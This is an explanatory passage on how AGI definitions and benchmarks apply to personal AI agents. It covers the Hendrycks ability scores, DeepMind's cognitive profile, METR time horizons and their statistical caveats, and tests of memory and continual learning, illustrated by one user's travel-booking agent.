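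It would be hard to control for what the model already knew, since Astra has probably processed many expense forms in training. Chollet's solution is to use tasks that need only the knowledge people are born with or acquire very early, such as that objects persist, that agents have goals, and the basics of number and geometry. Almost none of the tasks in Nadia's inbox are like that, so her agent could work perfectly for a year without revealing much about its intelligence in Chollet's sense. The model itself is easier to test. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra has nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, though ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of AGI.

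### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups, each with many narrower abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by looking for tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each of the ten abilities is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

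| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

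The points come from smaller tests. In one, the AI solves puzzles by finding the rule behind a grid of shapes, with one version presented in words and the other in pictures. On each version, it gets no points for scoring below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th and two from the 90th.

These totals are now out of date. The framework's website, also by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published an official score for a later model. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its scores from the 2025 paper. GPT-6 Astra would surely score higher than GPT-5, but we can only guess by how much.

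Equal weighting gives planning and consistently applying a user's preferences one point each out of a hundred, though these are two of the main things a personal agent is for. Taking initiative earns no points, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition omits autonomous agency and leaves unclear whether it is enough for an AI to perform when prompted. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for an AI that can operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence. They think it could arrive before or after AGI.

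### When notes count as memory

A personal agent is most likely to outscore its underlying model on long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Several of the tests cover abilities that a product like Muse might advertise. For example, the user asks the AI to always use the Oxford comma, or mentions a new job, and the examiner checks whether the AI applies this without a reminder after a week's worth of experiences. In other tests, the AI hears a story, or learns a phone number or a made-up procedure, and has to recall it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences.

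If a harness with good notes raised this ability from 0 to 6 points, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 63. The six points are hypothetical, but they match the six one-point items that written notes could plausibly handle: preferences, procedures, stories, past conversations, short texts and lists. Text files would help less with the other four points, which are for linking names with faces and voices (two points), remembering films, and reproducing visual designs.

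But those six points may not count under the paper's rules. The paper requires memory tests to take place in a new session with external tools disabled. It gives internet search as an example of an external tool, but doesn't specify whether a folder that the harness loads automatically is one too. If the folder counts as an external tool, Nadia's agent gets zero, like the model.

The paper's discussion favors the strict reading. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where developers use a model's strengths to cover up a missing ability. One example is putting everything into a huge context window because the model can't store anything. They say this is inefficient and expensive, and fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Another is having the model search documents, which can hide both its unreliable recall of what it learned in training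 and its lack of memory of its own experiences. They warn that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights to give it real memory.

OpenClaw's memory isn't exactly either of these. The paper describes what is missing as "a persistent, updatable store for private interactions", and Nadia's folder is such a store. A defender of the paper could reply that looking up facts is still no substitute for an integrated memory. The Lisbon trip gives that reply some support, because her agent had both budgets on disk and could still use the wrong one. But the paper's tests measure behavior, so the agent passes if it remembers the Oxford comma after a week and fails if it mixes up two budgets, wherever the information was stored. It probably makes sense to report both results, labeled as 57 for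 the model and 63 for the agent.

Todd similarly expected a newer model in an agentic harness to do better than GPT-5, especially at memory, though he doubted that it would reach full marks. To people who say that models already have the raw intelligence and only lack scaffolding, he replied that we don't have AGI yet if nobody has built that scaffolding. By the same reasoning, the scaffolding an agent already has ought to count when we judge whether it is AGI.

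How much the six points matter also depends on how the total score is calculated. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system can collect points for speed while retaining nothing between sessions, and says current models use long contexts and retrieval "to fake persistence". Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say an AI with a score of 90 and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

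*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean, and proposes a measure based on coherence instead. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 would get 0 instead of 57. If the same folder of notes earned it six points for memory, the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 58, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 63. Someone who thinks memory was the one crucial thing missing from language models is in effect using something like the geometric mean, and will find personal agents much more impressive.

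### DeepMind's cognitive profile

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, again including Legg, proposed another list of ten items, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

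Examiners would give the same private tasks for each faculty to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report the percentage of people the AI outperforms in each faculty. They wouldn't combine the scores, so a high score for knowledge couldn't make up for a low one for memory. A system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even then.

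They also think examiners should test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be hard to separate, and a result for the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test, since an AI that looks up a historical date hasn't shown that it remembers the date. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

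That condition is demanding for Nadia's agent. The agent can use its notes, but the people it competes with can use notebooks, and a person with a notebook is quite good at remembering a hotel budget. Under this condition, the agent gets credit for its notes only if it uses them better than people use theirs, whereas on the Hendrycks tests it might get no credit for them.

The framework covers several things that personal agents are supposed to do. One is prospective memory, remembering to do something at the right moment, like buying milk when you get to the store. A scheduled job can handle tasks tied to a time, and a heartbeat can help with other cues if the model notices them. Another is forgetting, which Burnell and colleagues count as an ability because outdated information gets in the way. Nadia's agent failed at this when it kept the €3,000 budget as current. The framework also includes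 judging where information came from, which an agent needs to do to avoid confusing Nadia's budget with her sister's.

Nobody can yet say how the agent would perform. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems and says that good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, which account for much of the difference between a good assistant and a bad one. It adds that a cognitive profile can't replace testing a product on the work it is meant to do.

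### Goertzel's proposed tests for proto-AGI

Goertzel also wants a profile, but one that shows whether a change to a system has moved it toward general intelligence. He writes that he tried and failed to come up with simple, elegant tests. Instead, he and several AI systems designed the ProtoAGI test suite, a collection of ten environments that include a maze, a simulated ecology, a robot garden, a software repository, a science lab and a society of agents. When he described it in August 2026, his team still had to build most of it.

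The weakest groups of abilities count at least as much as the average. If an update made Nadia's agent better at finding flights but worse at noticing outdated facts, Goertzel wouldn't automatically call that progress. The suite also tests retention, so an agent that has learned a new expense form should still be able to fill in the old one. To show transfer, it should be able to use what it learned on an airline's website when it books a hotel. Some tests reward it for not transferring what it learned, because an old method doesn't always apply. The suite also counts the work people do to rescue the system, which for Nadia would be the minutes she spends correcting it.

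Activity alone does not raise an agent's score. A group of agents that sends ten times as many messages to produce the same result should score worse, so 48 heartbeats a day would count against an agent unless they produced something useful.

Two of Goertzel's methods would work well on personal agents even without his environments. The first is to test every combination of parts. In an invented example, Nadia's agent completes 40 of 100 errands with neither notes nor a heartbeat, 50 with notes alone, 42 with a heartbeat alone and 60 with both. Notes add 10 and the heartbeat adds 2, but together they add 20, so 8 of the errands depend on the combination. These comparisons would directly test whether memory and continuous operation add anything that the model lacks by itself.

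His other method is to replace one part of the agent with something that already has the right answer. If an agent gets lost in a maze, the examiner gives it a perfect map. If it then finds its way, its own map was the problem; otherwise, its planning was. With Nadia's agent, the examiner would put the €2,000 budget in the prompt. If the agent still booked the expensive hotel, better memory wouldn't have helped.

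The suite can't settle whether a system counts as a proto-AGI, because Goertzel rejects a single AGI score and sets no passing mark. He calls OmegaClaw a proto-AGI before it has taken any of the tests. The term "proto-AGI" in the suite's name describes the systems he chooses to test.

### Whether AGI is a coherent target

All of this assumes that AGI is something a personal agent can be partway toward. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, has argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial, only different abilities that can work against one another. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also rejects the term, because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a table of definitions that differ on what AGI is. If these critics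 are right, there is no well-defined thing for "proto-AGI" to be an early form of.

LeCun's point is strongest against the idea of an intelligence that could do anything. The definitions above mostly avoid this objection by using people, with their specialties and gaps, as the standard. Chollet says that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and chooses the human range. Gopnik's point is harder to avoid, because if abilities trade off against each other, a total score can hide the weaknesses that came with an AI's strengths. This is a good reason to prefer profiles of separate abilities.

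Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has replied to this kind of objection that a region can be real even if its boundary is vague. Nobody can say exactly where the Alps begin, but Zermatt is clearly in them and Amsterdam isn't. Similarly, an AI that did every kind of mental work as well as capable people do would be an AGI on practically any definition, and a pocket calculator wouldn't be. This seems right, and it is enough to keep "AGI" useful as a word.

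It does less for "proto-AGI", which people use precisely for systems near the boundary. There the choice of definition decides the answer, as it does for Nadia's agent:

| Definition | What the agent lacks, or hasn't shown | Proto-AGI in the degree sense? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Better results than people, with high autonomy, at most paid work | Only loosely. It does some paid work, but the charter gives no partial credit |
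| Morris and colleagues | The level of a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Yes, at least "Emerging AGI", but ChatGPT already was in 2023 |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Human efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks in open-ended settings | Plausible for the model, unknown for the whole agent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten abilities, including memory storage without external tools | Yes. GPT-5 had 57 points without a harness, and the notes may or may not add more |
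| Burnell and colleagues | A measured profile that is at least at the human median in all ten faculties | Unknown until someone measures it |

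## Tests of planning and long tasks

The best-known evidence that AI can carry out long pieces of work is a chart from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. The chart plots each model's 50% time horizon, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. It does not show how long an AI can work by itself, though people often read it that way. The mistake is easy to make about personal agents because their makers advertise them as running around the clock.

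### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how it did this for the 228 tasks in the suite it was using in early 2026. Each task has instructions, such as to implement a function or train a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories), and is scored automatically. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the length of the task is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

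Each model then attempts the same tasks without help, usually several times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the model's probability of success on a task that takes people t minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and the slope β determines how much the odds fall each time task length doubles. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

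A hypothetical model with α = 4 and β = 0.5 has a 50% horizon of 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. On the curve, its chance of success is 73% for a 64-minute task and 27% for a 1,024-minute task (about 17 hours).

The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can handle by how long they take humans, not by how long the model runs. A model could get credit for a task that takes humans 16 hours even if the model finished it in 20 minutes. OpenClaw could also run a weak model every half hour for a year, and the model's horizon might still be four minutes.

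A horizon is also measured with the model in a particular harness. When METR switched to new testing software in early 2026, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes in the old software to 78 in the new, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Most of these differences were probably due to chance, since only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different success rates in the two systems. The choice between two ordinary harnesses seems to have a modest effect. These comparisons don't show how much months of notes would help an agent, because METR's tasks are self-contained and notes about earlier tasks would rarely help.

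### Where the old tasks ran out

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023 and that GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

The interval was so wide because METR needs tasks that a model usually fails in order to measure the limit of its ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Cotra (2026), counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The human times for long tasks were also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that it put at eight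 hours or more and had estimated the rest.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded the range the suite could measure. METR estimated its horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were that long. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy. METR added no models to the old chart after Mythos in May 2026. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts eight doublings between GPT-4 and the end of the chart.

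For later models, people had to extrapolate rather than measure. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd used an index of Anthropic's models to estimate that the best available AI could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Cotra guessed in March that time horizons on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

### The November update

METR published its replacement suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Horizons were still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's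 original estimate for 2019 to 2025. At the newer rate, a horizon grows about tenfold in a year, rather than a little over threefold.

The models did much worse on tasks that called for judgment. In one, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The standard was high, since METR's staff design evaluations for a living. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

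One likely reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This has worked very well for code and mathematics, where a program can check an answer immediately. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's move toward testing models on such tasks.

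A personal agent does both kinds of task. It can check right away whether an airline has issued a ticket. But it may not become clear for weeks, if ever, whether the agent declined an invitation tactfully, and Nadia may not tell the agent even if she finds out.

### From one step to a whole task

The 50% threshold is convenient for statistics, but few people would keep an assistant who botched half their jobs. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos "broke" the chart only at this arbitrary level, and that the old suite would still have had plenty of room if METR had required an 80% or 95% success rate. He is right, and the next question is how fast the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

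The simplest answer assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

p = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes tasks of length h half the time, tasks of length 2h a quarter of the time, and so on. Its 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. An agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would therefore have a horizon of about five hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

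The same arithmetic works with steps instead of minutes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from an error, will complete a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, that probability rises to about 90%. This helps explain how modest improvements in a model can greatly extend its horizon.

METR's results for real AI models don't fit the simple model well. tdo (2025) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 at both success rates in *tdko's Shortform*, and *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) quotes both for Opus 4.5. Naam gives the 80% figure for Mythos Preview.

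| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | h | 0.32h | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 4 h | at most 0.25 |

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. Opus 4.5 could do many more of the hard tasks but was hardly more reliable on easy ones. Extending METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.5 to a 95% success rate gives a horizon of only about two minutes, whereas a constant failure rate throughout a task would have given 21 minutes. Mythos Preview had a much longer 80% horizon, but its 50% horizon is uncertain, so the ratio between the two is also uncertain.

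The simple model fails mainly because two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Suppose half of all tasks suit an AI and half don't, and its 50% horizon is 20 hours on the first half and one hour on the second, with a constant failure rate within each half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours 15 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. This is because the AI fails some short tasks that don't suit it but can still complete long tasks that do.

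Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often a model got the same result every time it attempted the same task. If success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human, and each run were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. To a large extent, then, a model either can do a particular task or can't, and a 50% success rate reflects a mix of tasks it can and can't do more than an even chance on each attempt.

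Agents also recover from mistakes, which the step-by-step arithmetic leaves out. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, it will get through 100 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%. This is why OpenClaw's instructions include recovering from weak tool results and checking the work before finishing.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the shape of METR's curve isn't enough to tell whether agents become more or less error-prone as a task goes on, because quite different patterns of failure within a task can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these patterns, and METR has published tens of thousands of runs. Conclusions from these runs could still be wrong, because runs in the same batch may fail together for a shared reason, and the tasks that METR ran more often may not be typical.

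The choice of curve matters less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's logistic curve and an exponential decay to results on mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves gave similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper describes the logistic curve as a convenient form rather than an explanation of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

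### What survives the statistical criticism

The exact number of hours is the weakest part of a time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. If METR's times were off by as much as individual engineers' times differ, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. METR also drops failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

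A model's horizon also always depends on which tasks are chosen to measure it. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. The new figures are probably better, because METR removed or revised tasks that were confusing or had faulty scoring.

Errors in measuring task length affect doubling times less than they affect the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that makes every task look half as long also halves every model's horizon, but it doesn't change the growth rate. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, because the long tasks would then look too short compared with the short ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this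 without more data from METR. Changing the tasks did alter the trend. METR's doubling time for the period after 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the larger one, though horizons grew very fast on both.

Another objection is that the scale is uneven. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Nguyen and Fithian found a clear case of this in METR's data. They used AI models' successes and failures to estimate how hard each task was for the models, then compared this with how long the task took humans. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

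A curve that allowed for the flat stretch predicted the results of unseen tasks better than METR's method did. It mostly changed the estimates for older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. So METR's old chart seems to be a good picture of how fast software ability has grown, even if the times on its vertical axis are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear among longer tasks.

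Cotra also worries that very long tasks may mostly be collections of shorter ones. Debugging a failing test is a single hour-long job, because each action depends on everything before it, but a year-long software project usually consists of many shorter jobs that a team can divide up. If that is generally true, an AI that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to make progress on projects of any size, as long as it keeps good enough records. A horizon of a year would then not mean much more than one of a month. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from an intuitive grasp of the whole that the records don't capture.

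These criticisms are reasons to read "at least 16 hours" as "more than a working day, on tasks like these". They are not reasons to doubt that models have become much better at long programming tasks. It is harder to decide which other tasks are similar enough to count.

### Operating computers and doing office work

Some benchmarks are closer to what a personal agent does. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, which powered the first Dots:

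| Test | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Office work | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |

Astra solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's top tier, which hardly anyone can solve, but failed more than half of AutomationBench, which tests the kind of office work a great many people do. Researchers call this pattern jaggedness, meaning that a system is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. The gap is roughly what we would expect from METR's November results, because a computer can check a mathematical answer but much office work can't be checked that way.

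The percentages can't be compared directly, since each depends on how hard the tasks in that test were. They date from September 2026, and models have improved since then. They also measure Astra's performance in the harness that OpenAI used for testing. A Dot has its owner's accounts and notes, which might help, and approval rules, which might stop it halfway through a job.

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. A score of 72.6% could mean that Astra always completes about 73 of every 100 computer tasks and never completes the others, or that it has about a 73% chance of completing each one. In the first case, Nadia could learn within a few weeks which jobs to give it. In the second, she would have to check everything, although a second attempt would often succeed where the first had failed. Nguyen and Fithian's unanimous runs suggest that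 software tasks are closer to the first case, but someone would have to run computer-use tasks repeatedly to find out whether they are too.

### What follows for errands

METR's measurements don't show that an agent whose model has a 16-hour horizon can book a hotel successfully almost every time, even though the task takes a person perhaps 15 minutes.

METR's old suite contained software tasks but no errands, and in some other fields the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend the method to understanding videos, which found little correlation between human time and AI success. They also cite work from 2026 that found only a weak link across a broad range of economically useful tasks. Most errands take between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which human time predicts difficulty least well even for software tasks.

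Errands also have features that METR's original tasks mostly lack. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how those tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every METR task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a mistake. Performing well on long software tasks still requires planning and persistence, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark. But several of these differences matter for the hotel booking, because the hotel has its own interests, the budget is limited, and a wrong click on a non-refundable room costs money.

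When METR announced the time horizon in March 2025, it wrote that agents couldn't reliably do even remote executive assistance, and attributed this more to trouble stringing actions together than to a lack of skill or knowledge. Agents have since become much better at stringing actions together, which is good evidence that they have also become better at errands, but doesn't measure how much better. Success rates in real work can also be much lower than a benchmark horizon suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, for example, reports a 46% success rate for its agents in October on research tasks of two to four hours.

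For a personal agent, the number of errands matters as well as their length. Suppose Nadia's agent handles ten small errands a day and gets 99% of them right. It will make about three mistakes in a month of 300 errands. If the mistakes are independent, it has about a 5% chance of finishing the month without one. If they all come from one thing it can't do, such as dealing with a particular airline's website, she can take that job back and the agent will make almost no mistakes on the rest. The average score is the same in both cases. The damage also depends on whether the agent misfiles an email or sends a wrong payment, which is a reason to require approval for some actions even when an agent is very reliable.

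Arranging the Lisbon trip takes three weeks, but the work might take a person two hours, so METR's method would treat it as a two-hour task. The hard part is remembering the lower budget when it's time to book. A self-contained task can't test this, because it puts everything the model needs in the instructions or within reach.

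## Tests of memory and of learning something new

Researchers separately test three abilities: recalling a stored fact, using past experience to act better, and acquiring a new skill that lasts. In April, Nadia's agent might show the first by recalling what her Lisbon hotel cost, the second by filling in her company's expense form with fewer mistakes than in March, and the third by working out how to use an unfamiliar program and still knowing how in June. The agents of 2026 are much better at some of these than at others.

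### Recalling a long history

LongMemEval, one of the main tests of recall, consists of questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. *RecMem* (2026) describes a version with 500 questions, each on a history of 30 to 40 sessions and about 115,000 tokens. Some questions are about a detail the user mentioned once, and others require facts from several sessions. But many current models can fit the whole history in their context window, so they can read it instead of remembering it.

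*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) made the longest histories about a thousand times longer. It used records of roughly 500 jobs that AI agents attempted on websites, including an online shop and an office system. Its 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know, such as where to find a setting, how to do a common job, and which problems recur. The memory system receives the records one at a time. For each question, it passes up to 200,000 tokens of evidence to a separate model, which writes the answer.

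Without the history, the best model answered only 14.1% of the questions in a preliminary test, so general knowledge helped little. The best memory system, which saved the raw records as files and had a coding agent search them, scored 72.5%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with no special preparation, scored 69.3% but took about three minutes per question. The strongest conventional retrieval system that Wu and colleagues tested scored 48.5%. An ordinary folder of files can therefore work well as a memory if a capable model searches it and the files contain what the model needs.

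An agent can fail to learn from past experience even when it has the right records. Wu and colleagues gave Codex, running a smaller model, only the records that contained the answers. It got 89.7% of questions right overall, but 51.7% of those on recurring problems, in which an inexperienced worker sends a screenshot and needs advice.

### Acting on a fact that has changed

A personal agent also has to act on what it recalls. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests this with simulated jobs in customer support, IT and personal assistance. In one session, the user mentions a fact, such as a preferred meeting room, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. In the hardest version, the user changes the fact in a later session. The agent then gets a job that depends on the latest value, which the job's own materials don't include. It passes only if it leaves the simulated calendar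 or order system in the right state.

Agents without memory never succeeded at these jobs, which confirms that they couldn't guess the answers. On personal-assistant jobs in which a fact had changed, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 45% of the time when its memory retrieved past sessions by similarity. It succeeded every time when its memory was a running summary or a store of facts that overwrote old values. The retrieval system returned old and new values together without showing which was newer. Nadia's agent had the same problem with her two budgets.

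Across all three kinds of job, the retrieval memory supplied the latest value in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The sample is small and the model is old, but a quick check with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same general pattern.

The summaries did better than one might expect, since a summary can easily lose a detail. The model rewrote its summary after every session, so the new value replaced the old one. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests a similar ability in long conversations, where a correct answer must not rely on memories that are no longer valid.

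### Getting better with practice

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents 120 professional tasks, each made up of five assignments in the same job. In one task, an agent helps a team that makes computer chips. It lists which bug fixes affect the team's chip, uses that list to diagnose a fault, adapts the fixes, checks the chip's security, and writes notices for customers. To unlock the next assignment, the agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items.

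The best system was Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. With one chance to revise after feedback, it passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. OpenClaw passed 10% to 24% with six different models. Hermes, Nous Research's agent, did better with each of those models, passing 24% to 34%. None of the six was among the strongest models in the test, so OpenClaw's scores don't show what it could do with Opus 5.

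These scores are hard to interpret as measures of learning. An agent that never learns and has a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reaches would complete about 24% (0.75⁵) of the tasks and pass about 46% of all assignments, which is very close to Opus 5's result. But the later assignments have longer checklists, so Opus 5 may have learned enough to make up for the extra difficulty.

What is missing is a comparison with the same agent after someone has wiped its memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the difference on matched tasks:

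gain from memory = success with memory kept − success with memory reset

It also recommends comparing an agent that keeps organized notes with one that has the full history in its context window. If the first agent does no better, it benefited from having more text, and organizing the notes added nothing.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) included both comparisons in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. A model can't have picked up such rules in training, so it has to discover them by playing. Agents play each game five or ten times. The learning gain is their average score in the last two or three plays minus their average in the first two or three.

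| Model | Memory of earlier plays | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | None | 31.9 | +0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Complete record | 48.0 | +16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Complete record | 48.2 | +11.4 |

Each model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the record of earlier plays. This is good evidence that memory outside the model can add an ability the model lacks. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) found a similar pattern with Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Agents that turned feedback into written rules improved from trial to trial, while agents without this memory stayed level. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which has an interest in the result, but their finding is consistent with that of Li and colleagues.

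Li and colleagues also had 21 to 30 college students play each game. Averaged across games, the best student's peak score was 84.3, compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code and 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra in a more generic harness. But the best of two dozen students is a demanding standard, and the top five averaged 75.1, so a typical student must have peaked lower than Astra. The best students did explore more than the agents. After a worse game, the top three students set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

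How an agent should store its experience seems to depend on what it has learned. With Kimi K3, keeping the complete record worked better than four methods that extracted lessons, rules or procedures. In a game about making gems, an agent using one of these methods (with Opus 5) saw one combination of ingredients fail and wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. An agent that guesses a rule from one failure may need the original evidence to discover that the guess was wrong. Mishra and Mishra's results favored overwriting, but they tested facts that the user had explicitly changed. If Nadia lowers her budget, for example, the old figure is out of date.

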